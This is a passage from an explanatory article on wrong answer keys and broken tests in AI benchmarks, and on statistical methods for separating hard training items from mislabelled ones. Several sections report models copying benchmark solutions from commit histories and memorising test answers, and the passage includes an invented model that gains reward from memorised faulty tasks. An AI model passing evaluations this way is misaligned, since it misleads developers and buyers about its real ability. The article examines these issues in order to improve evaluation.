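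The same sample contained a task whose test fails correct solutions. The task is to write an operator that checks whether a value is absent from a list. The test supplies the value 3 and a list without a 3, so the operator should return "true", but the test expects "false". The programmers first wrote the operator incorrectly and later fixed it, while the benchmark kept the old test.

OpenAI had a stake in how SWE-Bench Pro was judged. In April 2026, *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that the company's new model scored 58.6% on the benchmark, behind the 64.3% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. But an outside estimate is close to OpenAI's. Someone who had audited the whole set estimated, in a reply to the LessWrong post, that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's two counts fall to about 23% and 25% when tasks whose main fault was lax tests are excluded.

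By the time of the audit, the best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. By the agents' count, about 170 tasks had faults other than lax tests, which leaves 561 that an ordinary good solution could pass. The model must therefore have passed at least 26 of the 170. By the engineers' count, it passed at least 36 of about 180.

A model could have passed some of these by working out an unstated detail from the surrounding code, remembering the original solution, or looking it up. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories (records of past code changes). A rise from 75% to 80% on this benchmark may therefore reflect little improvement in programming.

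### Error rates by difficulty

None of these audits tests whether harder items have more errors to begin with. The best evidence comes from FrontierMath, a collection of unpublished mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. Because the tiers are based on the level of the mathematics, they measure difficulty independently of the answer keys.

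The audit began after OpenAI found more errors than expected while testing its models, according to QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Epoch AI had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 look for suspicious problems, and mathematicians then reviewed those problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that the AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released in June, changed 42% of them. The table uses the counts in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

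| Tiers | Problems before the audit | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 42.7% |
| 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38.0% |

Tier 4, the hardest tier, did not have a higher error rate, but with only 50 problems, the result is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 26% to 52%. The audit may also have missed more errors in this tier, because a model is less likely to detect a wrong answer key on a problem it can't solve.

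Epoch removed a larger share of the faulty problems in Tier 4 (7 of 19) than in the lower tiers (5 of 128). Faults in research-level problems may be harder to repair, or repairs may take more of an expert's time than a replacement is worth.

Comparisons between benchmarks suggest that errors become more common with difficulty, but they are less reliable than comparisons within one. Vendrow and colleagues changed or removed 9% of GSM8K's school problems, far below the 42% in FrontierMath. But different people wrote the two sets, and the auditors used different methods and standards. The assumption remains plausible across such a wide range of difficulty, but FrontierMath's tiers don't support it.

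Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-written questions from many fields. Its organisers tried each proposed question on leading models, kept those that the models failed and offered prizes for the best. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, later reviewed the text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* (2025) reports its estimate that published research directly contradicted the recorded answers to 29% of them. One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The recorded answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only a few atoms and which may not be a gas.

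FutureHouse partly blamed the review process, which did not require reviewers to check a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. The organisers later had experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, and reported that the experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Even the lower figure is high, but we can't tell how much of it comes from selecting questions that models failed, because the exam left out the questions that models answered correctly and nobody audited those for comparison.

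### How wrong keys imitate a limit on ability

Epoch AI had expected fewer errors. When it released FrontierMath in 2024, it estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty. In October 2025, its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* assumed a cautious error rate of 10% to estimate how many problems were beyond the models of the time.

The analysis counted a problem as within reach if any model had solved it in any run. GPT-5 solved 29% of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 in a typical run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. The gain from each doubling of the number of runs fell from 5.4 percentage points to 1.5. Epoch then chose ten of the unsolved problems at random and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, but it solved none of them. All the models together had solved 165 problems, or 57%, and Epoch guessed that unlimited repetition would bring the total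 to no more than 70%. Subtracting 10% for errors from the remaining 30% left 20% that were probably too hard.

Wrong answer keys would also produce a plateau like this. The answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so a model almost never matches a random wrong key by luck, however often it tries. The 2026 audit found errors in 128 of 300 problems in these tiers, close to the number that no model had yet solved (125 of 290). These may not be the same problems, because a model can still give the recorded answer despite some errors. But the estimate that 20% of the problems were too hard relied on an error rate about a quarter of the actual rate.

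Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a similar case on a smaller scale, in which the statement of one public problem contained a mistake and several models had correctly answered the problem as written.

The corrections also complicate comparisons over time, because a model's score can rise without any change in the model. OpenAI reported a score of 35.4% for GPT-5.5 on the original Tier 4, which corresponds to 17 of the 48 private problems. On the corrected version, GPT-5.5 scored about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. If it still solved those 17 and also solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have 29 of the remaining 41, or 71%. The repairs could therefore account for most of the 40-point rise, and different test settings or chance probably contributed the rest.

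### Problems that looked broken and were hard

Even when a benchmark has a high error rate, discarding every item that no model can solve can remove many sound items. When Epoch released Tier 4 in July 2025, models had solved only 3 of its 50 problems in all their attempts combined. At most 19 of the other 47 were flawed, so at least 28 needed no correction. Epoch could repair a further 12 of the original 50.

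Models have now solved all the problems that Epoch kept. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected set (40 of the 41 private problems) and had solved the only problem that no model had solved before. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score to 98% and describes the tier as saturated. The one problem that Astra missed in the scored run was also solvable, since a model had solved it at least once by then.

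These passes are good evidence that the keys are right, because two independent solutions are unlikely to arrive at the same wrong large number. They would be much weaker evidence if the model had seen the answers. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to the solutions to 28 of the 48 original private Tier 4 problems, while Epoch withheld the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Pro, solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the withheld ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but memorised answers would have produced the opposite pattern.

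That comparison does not cover Astra, but there is other evidence for the last unsolved problem. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote it, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while the new solution was quite close to his own. A correct argument is better evidence than a matching number, since a model could have memorised the number alone.

The other audits also found sound items among those flagged as suspect. Vendrow and colleagues kept 99 of the 219 GSM8K questions they examined (45%) unchanged. Of the 286 SWE-Bench Pro tasks the filter flagged, the reviewing agents judged 86 not broken, and the engineers did not count 37 as broken. A developer who deletes every item with a disagreement will therefore remove many of the hard ones.

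### When rankings reverse

A wrong answer key doesn't lower a model's score on a problem that the model can't solve anyway, so faults in the hardest items tend to penalise the strongest models. In January 2026, Epoch found that its grader had been rejecting correct answers to one Tier 4 problem, which five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had solved. Epoch also corrected the statement of a second problem and ran it again on every model that had scored above 10%. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 on its "high" setting solved the new version. Each of the 48 private problems is worth 2.1 points, so these two models gained about 4 points over most of their competitors from the two corrections.

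A model can also score higher by reproducing wrong labels. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated the share of wrong labels in the test sets of ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. An algorithm selected likely errors and paid workers checked them, confirming about half. The estimate was at least 3.3% on average, and 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

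They then scored image classifiers on the mislabelled photographs. The models that best matched the original labels tended to do worst against the corrected ones. Larger networks seemed to have learned some of the annotators' habitual mistakes along with the correct labels. ResNet-50 beats the smaller ResNet-18 on ImageNet as a whole, but with corrected labels the order would reverse if the share of originally mislabelled photographs rose by 6%. Selecting a hard subset can raise that share by much more. If the subset keeps its wrong labels, the developer then rewards the model for repeating mistakes that the corrected labels would penalise.

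Suppose a buyer uses the 138 audited tasks from SWE-bench Verified as a hard subset and pays in proportion to the number passed. Model A is better at programming, but model B has memorised the solutions to 31 of the faulty tasks. The results below are invented.

| Tasks | Model A passes | Model B passes |
|---|---|---|
| 362 others | 350 | 335 |
| 56 hard and sound | 40 | 25 |
| 82 faulty | 4 | 31 |
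| All 500 | 394 (78.8%) | 391 (78.2%) |
| Hard subset of 138 | 44 (31.9%) | 56 (40.6%) |

Model A is slightly ahead on the full benchmark and far ahead on the tasks that are both hard and sound. On the hard subset as a whole, model B leads by almost 9 points and earns 27% more. The same 31 memorised solutions add 6.2 points on the full benchmark and 22.5 on the hard subset. Restricting payment to hard tasks, which was meant to reward programming skill more precisely, therefore increased the reward for memorised solutions.

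Passes on faulty items can help expose this kind of memorisation. If a model without inside knowledge had a 5% chance of guessing the unstated detail in each of the 82 tasks, it would pass about four, as model A does. Passing 31 by luck would be practically impossible. A single pass is much weaker evidence, because a programmer might well choose a name like `get_annotation`. A large number of passes could also mean that the auditors wrongly judged some tasks impossible.

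Direct questioning can help decide between these explanations. For every task in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns to elicit memorized details. Each model reproduced the original fix or specific wording from the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its ID, and its answer included the exact pattern the fix used to check usernames. OpenAI also found signs that models were more likely to pass tasks they had seen in training, because they knew details that the tests required but the descriptions left out.

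## Telling difficult items from faulty ones

People can often tell whether a task is faulty by working through it, but few developers have the resources to do that for a training set with millions of items. They first look for signs that are easier to check. The easiest to get is the loss, which training computes anyway, but the loss alone can't distinguish hard items from faulty ones.

### Twenty photographs with the same loss

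Suppose a developer trains a model to tell dogs from foxes on 1,000 photographs. The model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.95 on 980 of them, for a loss of 0.05 each. On the other 20, all labelled "dog", it gives the label a probability of 0.05, for a loss of 3.0 each. Those 20 could show a rare breed of dog with red fur and a pointed face, or they could show foxes that an annotator mislabelled.

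| What the 20 photographs show | Items with loss 0.05 | Items with loss 3.0 | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rare breed, correctly labelled | 980 | 20 | Give them more weight |
| Foxes labelled "dog" | 980 | 20 | Correct or remove them |

The two lists of losses are identical, so any rule that uses only the losses must treat both datasets the same way. Focal loss would upweight the 20 photographs in both, and DORO's trimming could drop them in both. A labelling error is more likely in a high-loss photograph than in an ordinary one. But if the developer thought at the start that rare dogs and mislabelled foxes were equally likely, they have no reason to change that view after seeing the losses.

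Breaking the tie takes information from outside the list. If an expert who is right 90% of the time looks at one photograph and calls it a fox, the odds become 9 to 1 that the label is wrong. If a second, equally accurate expert agrees, and their mistakes are independent, the odds rise to 81 to 1. Two experts who had never heard of the breed would add much less, because they would probably make the same mistake.

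### Losses early in training

A common way to use the loss relies on timing. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction*, start from the observation that networks take longer to learn random labels than correct ones. Early in training, a histogram of the losses therefore tends to have one hump near zero and another at higher values. They fit a curve to each hump and compute the probability that an item belongs to the higher one:

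P(high-loss group | ℓ) = λf₁(ℓ) / (λf₁(ℓ) + (1 − λ)f₀(ℓ)).

Here f₁ and f₀ are the fitted curves for the high-loss and low-loss groups, and λ is the share of items in the high-loss group. If λ is 2% and an item's loss is 50 times as likely under the high-loss curve as under the low-loss curve, the probability that the item belongs to the high-loss group is about 50%.

The developer has to measure the losses before the network memorises the wrong labels. When half of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, an ordinary network's accuracy on correctly labelled images peaked at 84.8% and dropped to 55.9% by the end of training. By then the network had learned many of the wrong labels, and its losses on those images had fallen.

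Treating the high-loss group as errors relies on an assumption that the calculation does not establish. The rare dogs would fall into the group along with any mislabelled foxes. Arazo and colleagues themselves warn that removing suspected errors is difficult because hard items can look like noisy ones.

### Dataset cartography

A full record of training has more information than one snapshot. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, summarise it with two numbers. *Confidence* is the average probability that the model gives to the recorded label over E passes through the data, and *variability* is the standard deviation of that probability:

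μ = (1/E) Σ pₑ and σ = √((1/E) Σ (pₑ − μ)²).

These invented histories show the main patterns.

| Probability of the recorded label in five passes | Confidence | Variability | Region of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.03 | Easy to learn |
| 0.20, 0.70, 0.30, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.23 | Ambiguous |
| 0.05, 0.04, 0.06, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.02 | Hard to learn |

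"Ambiguous" here means only that the model's prediction keeps changing, not that competent judges disagree. On SNLI, a set of about 500,000 sentence pairs, Swayamdipta and colleagues found that judges disagree more often about items with low confidence, whatever their variability.

To test whether low confidence indicates errors, researchers flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of about 40,000 fill-in-the-blank questions, and retrained the model. A simple classifier that used only confidence then separated flipped labels from correct ones perfectly. The test was easy because they had flipped labels only on easy items.

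They then applied the classifier to the original datasets. It flagged 31 items in WinoGrande and about 15,000 in SNLI. Two of the researchers relabelled a sample of flagged and unflagged items without seeing the recorded labels or the classifier's decisions.

| Dataset | Flagged items that were mislabelled or ambiguous | Unflagged items that were mislabelled or ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 67% | 13% |
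| SNLI | 76% | 4% |

The left column gives the *precision*, the share of flagged items that are really faulty. The *recall*, the share of all faulty items that the method flags, is much lower. In SNLI, the classifier flagged about 11,400 faulty items (76% of 15,000) and missed about 19,400 (4% of the 485,000 unflagged items), so its recall was about 37%. In WinoGrande, the same calculation gives a recall below 1%. These estimates are rough, since 4% of a sample of 50 is only two items. The WinoGrande figures are also less certain because the paper describes a sample of 50 flagged items but reports only 31 flagged items in total.

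A quarter of the flagged SNLI items were sound, and low-confidence items can be useful for training. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on only the lowest-confidence third of WinoGrande, and it scored 77.9% on similar questions, compared with 73.3% for a random third and 79.7% for the full dataset. On a separate test set it scored 87.2%, slightly above the 86.0% for the full dataset. The most variable third did a little better on both tests. Deleting every low-confidence item would therefore remove some of the most useful training data.

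The same weakness would affect the visual questions that Karamcheti and colleagues studied, where persistently low confidence rarely meant a wrong label. *Pointwise usable information* is a related measure of how much a model can learn about an item's label from its input. According to *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021), it gives the lowest scores to items in the same hard-to-learn region. It therefore also can't show which of those items are errors.

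### Area under the margin

Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, compare the recorded label with its strongest rival. If a photograph of a bird has the label "dog", training on that photograph raises its score for "dog", while training on correctly labelled birds raises its score for "bird". The *margin* in one pass through the data is the raw score for the recorded label minus the highest score for any other label. The *area under the margin* is the average over T passes:

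AUM = (1/T) Σ (score for recorded label − highest other score).

A strongly negative average suggests that similar images have been pulling against the label.

The cutoff between suspicious and ordinary values depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-100 with 40% wrong labels, up to 40% of the correctly labelled images had a negative average, so a cutoff at zero would have removed many sound items. Pleiss and colleagues set the cutoff with deliberate errors:

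1. Add a class that does not exist. In a dataset of N items and c classes, move N/(c + 1) randomly chosen items into it.
2. Train the network, but stop before it starts to memorise difficult items.
3. Find the value that 99% of the moved items fall below.
4. Flag every other item at or below that value, then repeat with a different set of moved items so that every item gets a test.

When label errors were random and noise rates were high, the method's precision and recall were both at least 90%. It did worst on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet at low noise rates, which are closer to those of a carefully labelled dataset. On the original CIFAR-100, removing the 13% of images that the method flagged lowered the test error from 33.0% to 31.8%. This is evidence that the removed images were harmful overall, but many of them could still have been correctly labelled. On ImageNet, removing 2.7% of the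 images raised the error slightly, from 24.2% to 24.4%.

The cutoff can miss label errors that follow a pattern. Suppose 40% of all birds are labelled "dog" and the rest are labelled correctly. A network that learns these frequencies gives a bird a probability of about 60% for "bird" and 40% for "dog", so a mislabelled bird has a margin of log(0.4/0.6) = −0.4. With ten real classes, the network gives the artificial class a probability of only about 1/11, so an item deliberately moved to that class typically has a margin of log(1/10) = −2.3. The cutoff misses the mislabelled birds because their margins are much higher than those of the moved items.

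Pleiss and colleagues found the same weakness when they changed labels from each class to the next. With 20% of the labels wrong on CIFAR-10, the network's error after cleaning was 10.3%, close to the 9.2% for a network trained on only the correct labels. With 40% wrong, the errors were 41.3% and 10.8%. They expect such heavy, systematic noise to be uncommon in practice.

### What later training erases

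In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) split the training data in half and train a network on the first half until it gives every item in that half its recorded label. They then train the network on the second half alone and record when it permanently stops giving each first-half item that label. This is the item's *second-split forgetting time*.

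In experiments, networks forgot mislabelled items quickly and rare ones slowly, and they mostly did not forget items from complex groups. In a set of film reviews, one of the first sentences the networks forgot was "The bottom line is the piece works brilliantly", which was mislabelled "negative".

Their mathematical model explains why training on the second half helps. A mislabelled item belongs to a common group, so the second half contains many similar items with the right label, and training on them corrects the prediction. A rare item has no close matches there, so its prediction hardly changes at first. With unlimited training, the network eventually forgets the rare item too.

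A test on real images used a version of CIFAR-100 whose categories contained subgroups ranging from 500 images down to 32. The size of an image's subgroup strongly affected how long the network took to learn the image but hardly affected how long it took to forget it. Filtering by forgetting time is therefore less likely to discard rare groups than filtering by learning speed.

It had no consistent advantage for finding random wrong labels in general. The table gives the probability that each measure ranks a random mislabelled item as more suspicious than a random correctly labelled one.

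| Dataset | Learning time | Accuracy over first training | Confidence over first training | Forgetting time | Learning and forgetting combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 0.834 | 0.912 | 0.786 | 0.931 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.740 | 0.900 | 0.947 | 0.938 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.700 | 0.899 | 0.860 | 0.865 | 0.926 |

Forgetting time beat every older measure only on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. The combination did best on all three datasets, which suggests that the two stages of training provide different information.

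The method also discards sound items that resemble another class. After Maini and colleagues trained a network to tell horses from aeroplanes, the first images it forgot included correctly labelled aeroplanes against green backgrounds and horses against blue ones. The network had relied on the background, and most images in the second half fitted that shortcut. The method could also discard the rare dogs in the opening example, because the second half would contain many foxes that look like them.

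The result also depends on the learning rate. A large network can learn the second half without forgetting anything if the rate is very low, and can forget everything if it is very high. The mathematical model assumes the second half has no wrong labels. If annotators had mislabelled foxes in both halves, the second round of training would reinforce the error.

### Distance from the centre of a class

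Before its final layer, a network converts each image into a list of numbers, called features, and tends to give similar images similar features. A bird mislabelled "dog" may therefore have features far from those of most images labelled "dog", even if its loss is no higher than that of an unusual dog.

Forouzesh and Thiran (2023), in *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*, tested this idea with known amounts of hardness and noise. They divided the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet among five levels of hardness and five levels of noise, with eight classes for each of the 25 combinations. The noisiest classes had up to 40% of their labels replaced at random. They made items harder in three separate experiments:

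- **Few examples.** The hardest classes had one-sixteenth as many images as the easiest.
- **Varied examples.** All classes had equally many images, but the easiest consisted mostly of altered copies of a few originals.
- **Closeness to the boundary.** Small changes to the pixels moved an image towards another class, as judged by a strong pre-trained model, without changing that model's answer.

Loss rose with both hardness and noise, and confidence fell with both, so neither measure could separate the two. The area under the margin and the other older measures had the same problem. Only the paper's own measure, the *static centroid distance*, rose with noise but not with hardness. It is the distance between an item's features and the average features of all items with the same recorded label, measured when the network first reaches 50% accuracy on the training data.

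To filter a dataset, they combine this distance with accuracy, the share of training passes in which the network predicted the recorded label. They sort the items into three clusters and remove the one with high distance and low accuracy. Each cell in the table gives the share of wrong labels removed, followed by the share of the hardest correctly labelled items kept.

| Filter | Few examples | Varied examples | Close to the boundary |
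|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the margin, cut at the median | 86% / 0.1% | 90% / 37% | 99% / 51% |
| Final loss, clustered | 10% / 57% | 34% / 66% | 22% / 79% |
| Total loss over training, clustered | 52% / 12% | 63% / 69% | 97% / 70% |
| Distance and accuracy, clustered | 46% / 61% | 43% / 68% | 68% / 77% |

With few examples, only the distance filter both removed nearly half of the errors and kept most of the hard items. A network trained on the filtered data reached 34.9% accuracy, compared with 30.3% after filtering by total loss. On the varied examples, however, total loss removed more errors and kept slightly more hard items. It also gave slightly higher accuracy in the other two experiments (45.6% against 45.4%, and 50.7% against 49.8%). The distance filter is therefore the most consistent of the four, but it left between a third and more than half of the wrong labels in place.

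The margin performed poorly with few examples partly because of the cutoff. Forouzesh and Thiran removed the half of the data with the lowest margins, although only 20% of the labels were wrong, and did not use the artificial class that Pleiss and colleagues designed for choosing a cutoff.

The experiments also did not test the case in the opening example. Forouzesh and Thiran made whole classes rare, and each rare class had its own centre. The 20 unusual dogs belong to a large class whose centre lies among ordinary dogs, so they would probably be far from that centre even if their labels were correct. A large group of patterned errors causes the opposite problem, because it pulls the class centre towards itself and so reduces its own distance from the centre.

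### Faults with an ordinary loss

The methods so far look for items that stand out, but some faulty ones don't. Shin, Ha and colleagues (2020), in *Which Strategies Matter for Noisy Label Classification?*, gave 40% of the images in three datasets wrong labels. When the wrong labels were random, the mislabeled images had clearly higher losses than the correctly labeled ones. When the errors were *asymmetric*, always swapping the same pairs of classes, the two groups had similar losses, and the variation in each image's predictions over recent passes differed only slightly between them.

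Shin and colleagues found that few items with both low loss and high variation had wrong labels. Their method, FOCI, bases an item's weight on

√(p × V),

where p is the current probability of the recorded label and V is the variance of that probability over recent passes. For example, an item with p = 0.6 and V = 0.09 gets 0.23, a mastered item with p = 0.99 and V = 0.0001 gets 0.01, and an item with p = 0.01 and the same low variance gets 0.001. The method then rescales these values and removes some suspected errors altogether.

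On CIFAR-100 with 40% asymmetric noise, ordinary training reached 45.3% accuracy. A method that favoured items with low losses reached 47.3%, one that favoured uncertain items 50.3%, and FOCI 59.5%. FOCI's advantage depends on the pattern of errors. When the wrong labels resembled the mistakes of a trained network, FOCI scored 57.9% and SELFIE, an earlier method that also combines loss and uncertainty, 57.8%.

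FOCI gives no weight to an item if the network consistently predicts a different label, so it would remove all 20 of the rare dogs. It also requires an estimate of the noise rate.

Sometimes the input is at fault. In *Exponentiated Gradient Reweighting for Robust Training Under Label Noise and Beyond*, Majidi, Amid and colleagues (2021) blurred 40% of the training images in Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, but kept the labels correct. The blurred and sharp images had about the same average loss throughout training, so a filter based on loss could not have separated them.

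One method calculated the sharpness of each image's edges and gave blurred images less weight, which raised accuracy from 89.1% to 90.1%. A network trained only on sharp images reached 91.4%. On blurred ImageNet images, a similar method that used a model's rating of visual quality improved accuracy by only 0.2 points. Both methods work because the developer already knows which fault to look for.

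### Comparing predictions across models

A model that has trained on a wrong label may have memorised it. *Confident learning*, which Northcutt and colleagues used to select likely errors in ten test sets, avoids this by using predictions from models that never trained on the item. To apply it to a training set, a developer divides the data into parts and predicts each part's labels with a model trained on the others.

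The method then sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability that the models give that class on items labelled with it. It flags an item if another class reaches its own threshold and the recorded class either falls short of its threshold or has a lower probability than the other class. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 for huskies and 0.8 for wolves. The method flags a photograph labelled "wolf" with probabilities of 0.55 for husky and 0.40 for wolf, because only "husky" reaches its threshold. It does not flag a photograph labelled "husky" with probabilities of 0.55 for wolf and 0.40 for husky, even though the models' best guess contradicts the label, because 0.55 is below the threshold for wolves.

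These thresholds prevent the method from flagging a whole class merely because models predict it with low confidence. They don't protect a rare group that models misclassify with high confidence, such as the dogs that look like foxes. When Northcutt and colleagues had people check the flagged items, the reviewers confirmed that about half were mislabeled.

Benchmark developers can compare results from many models of different ability. Strong models should pass a sound item more often than weak ones. Truong and colleagues (2025) therefore treat an item as suspect if strong models fail it and weak ones pass. One way to measure this is to correlate passing the item with overall score across the models. The example below uses six invented models.

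| Overall score | Hard item | Suspect item | Item that all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| 50% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 60% | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| 70% | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 80% | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 90% | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Correlation with score | 0.88 | −0.62 | Undefined |

The negative correlation is a reason to check the answer key, but with only six models it is weak evidence. If the two passes had fallen at random among the six, the correlation would be this low 13% of the time. A similar pattern appeared on the original GSM8K test, where the weaker Llama 405B matched more faulty keys than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

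The comparison assumes that one overall score describes ability well. A weaker model trained on chemistry could pass a sound chemistry question that stronger general models fail. A broken coding task can look sound if the strongest models have memorised its unstated details. If no model passes an item, the correlation can't help.

### Solving the problem again

For language-model tasks, a more direct test is to solve the problem independently and compare the result with the recorded answer. The solver can be a model or a person, but shouldn't see the recorded answer first, because it is easier to find an argument for a given answer than to notice that it is wrong. If the two answers look different, a judge first has to decide whether they are equivalent, as ½ and 0.5 are. An expert can then examine any that conflict, preferably without knowing which answer came from the dataset.

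The benchmark audits of 2025 and 2026 used versions of this procedure. The precision of their initial flags was about 55% for GSM8K, 59% for SWE-bench Verified, and 70% or 87% for SWE-Bench Pro, depending on which review we count.

These audits provide much less evidence about recall, because the auditors mostly did not examine the unflagged items. The first AI-assisted count of errors in FrontierMath was about a third of the problems, but the final revision changed 42%. If the extra changes all corrected errors that the first count had missed, that count's recall was at most about 80%.

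A random sample of the unflagged items would give a better estimate, but it has to be large. Suppose an audit has confirmed 200 errors, and reviewers check 100 of the 10,000 unflagged items and find no errors. The true error rate among the unflagged items could still be as high as 3%, which would mean 300 missed errors and a recall of 40%.

Experts also make mistakes. They approved the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and FutureHouse and the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam estimated different error rates for similar questions.

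A model judge is cheaper than an expert, but even if it compares answers accurately, its verdicts can be wrong when the reference answers are wrong. Zhu and Kang checked their judge manually and found no mistakes, but they could have missed mistakes in the model-written list of valid answers that the judge relied on.

### When models agree on a wrong answer

Developers often reduce the solver's mistakes by asking several models and trusting the answer they agree on. This works well if the models err independently. Suppose three models are each wrong 20% of the time, with their wrong answers spread evenly over the same ten values. All three then give the same wrong answer on only 8 problems in 100,000.

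Models learn from much of the same text and can make the same mistakes. On the pen-and-coffee question, for example, a majority vote would have replaced a correct answer key with a wrong one.

The danger is greatest on hard problems, where models agree on the right answer less often and share a mistake more often. In the following invented example, each set has 2,000 problems, 100 of which have wrong answer keys. The check flags a key when three models agree on a different answer. We assume that when the models share a mistake on a problem with a wrong key, the key contains the same mistake, so the check does not flag it.

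| | Easier problems | Hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| All three models give the right answer | 90% | 10% |
| All three models give the same wrong answer | 1% | 5% |
| Wrong keys flagged | 90 | 10 |
| Correct keys flagged | 19 | 95 |
| Precision | 83% | 10% |
| Recall | 90% | 10% |

A developer could almost rely on automatic replacement of the answer keys for the easier problems, but for the hardest problems it would correct 10 keys and make 95 correct ones wrong. Adding a fourth model with similar training would remove few of the mistakes the models share.

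Models may not agree on the answers to problems at the limit of their ability, which leaves no consensus to check the answer key against. When Epoch AI released the hardest tier of FrontierMath, models had solved so few of its problems that their answers were little help in checking the keys. A proof that a program can check is better evidence in such cases, because its validity doesn't depend on how many models reach the same answer. But someone still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the original problem.

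### The methods compared

The sound items at risk differ from method to method, so a developer should choose a method partly by which hard items matter most.

| Method | What it needs | What it catches best | Sound items it tends to discard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early loss | One set of losses before memorisation | Random wrong labels | Items that the model learns late |
| Dataset cartography | Probabilities from every pass | Labels that the model never learns | Items too hard for the current model |
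| Area under the margin | Raw scores and an artificial class | Random wrong labels | Rare items that resemble another class |
| Second-split forgetting | A second labelled set and more training | Labels that similar items contradict | Exceptions to a shortcut, such as a horse against a blue background |
| Distance from the class centre | Features from partway through training | Items unlike the rest of their class | Rare subgroups of a large class |
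| Loss with uncertainty | Recent predictions and a noise rate | Some patterned errors | Items that the model consistently misclassifies |
| Confident learning | Predictions from models that did not train on the item | Labels that confident predictions contradict | Rare items that resemble another class |
| Item response statistics | Results from many models of varying ability | Items that weak models pass and strong ones fail | Items that require a specialised skill |
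| Agreement among solvers | Several models that can solve the problem | Wrong keys on easier problems | Problems with a common trap |
| Expert review | Time, expertise and the full task | Most faults, including impossible tasks | Items beyond the reviewers' knowledge |

Automatic flagging is most useful for deciding which items an expert should see. In SNLI, by the estimates above, reviewers who read the 15,000 flagged items would find about 11,400 mislabelled or ambiguous ones, compared with about 900 in 15,000 random items. They could also return the other 3,600 flagged items to the training set, whereas automatic deletion would lose them.

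## Reward rules that tolerate faulty items

Expert review seldom finds every faulty item, so some will remain in the training data. A well-chosen weighting rule can limit their weight, but every such rule also reduces the weight of some sound items.

### Capping the weight

*Generalised cross-entropy* replaces the usual loss, −log q, with

(1 − q^k) / k,

where q is the probability that the model gives to the recorded answer and k is a setting between 0 and 1. As k approaches 0, the formula turns into ordinary cross-entropy. In a two-class model, an item's pull becomes q^k(1 − q), which is the cross-entropy pull multiplied by q^k. The extra factor is close to 1 for items the model has learned and close to 0 for labels it considers very unlikely.

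The table shows the results of applying both losses, with k = 0.7, to the earlier batch of 1,000 items. In that batch, q is 0.9 for the easy items, 0.3 for the hard ones and 0.01 for the mislabelled ones.

| Items | Pull of each, cross-entropy | Pull of each, generalised | Share of total, cross-entropy | Share of total, generalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 easy | 0.100 | 0.093 | 71.5% | 87.6% |
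| 40 hard | 0.700 | 0.301 | 21.1% | 12.0% |
| 10 mislabelled | 0.990 | 0.039 | 7.4% | 0.4% |

The mislabelled items lose almost all their influence, but the hard items lose more than half of theirs. A sound item that starts at q = 0.01 also loses almost all its influence, because the formula treats it exactly like a mislabelled one. In a model with one adjustable score per item, raising q from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about seven times as many small steps as under cross-entropy, or about 19 times as many with k = 1.

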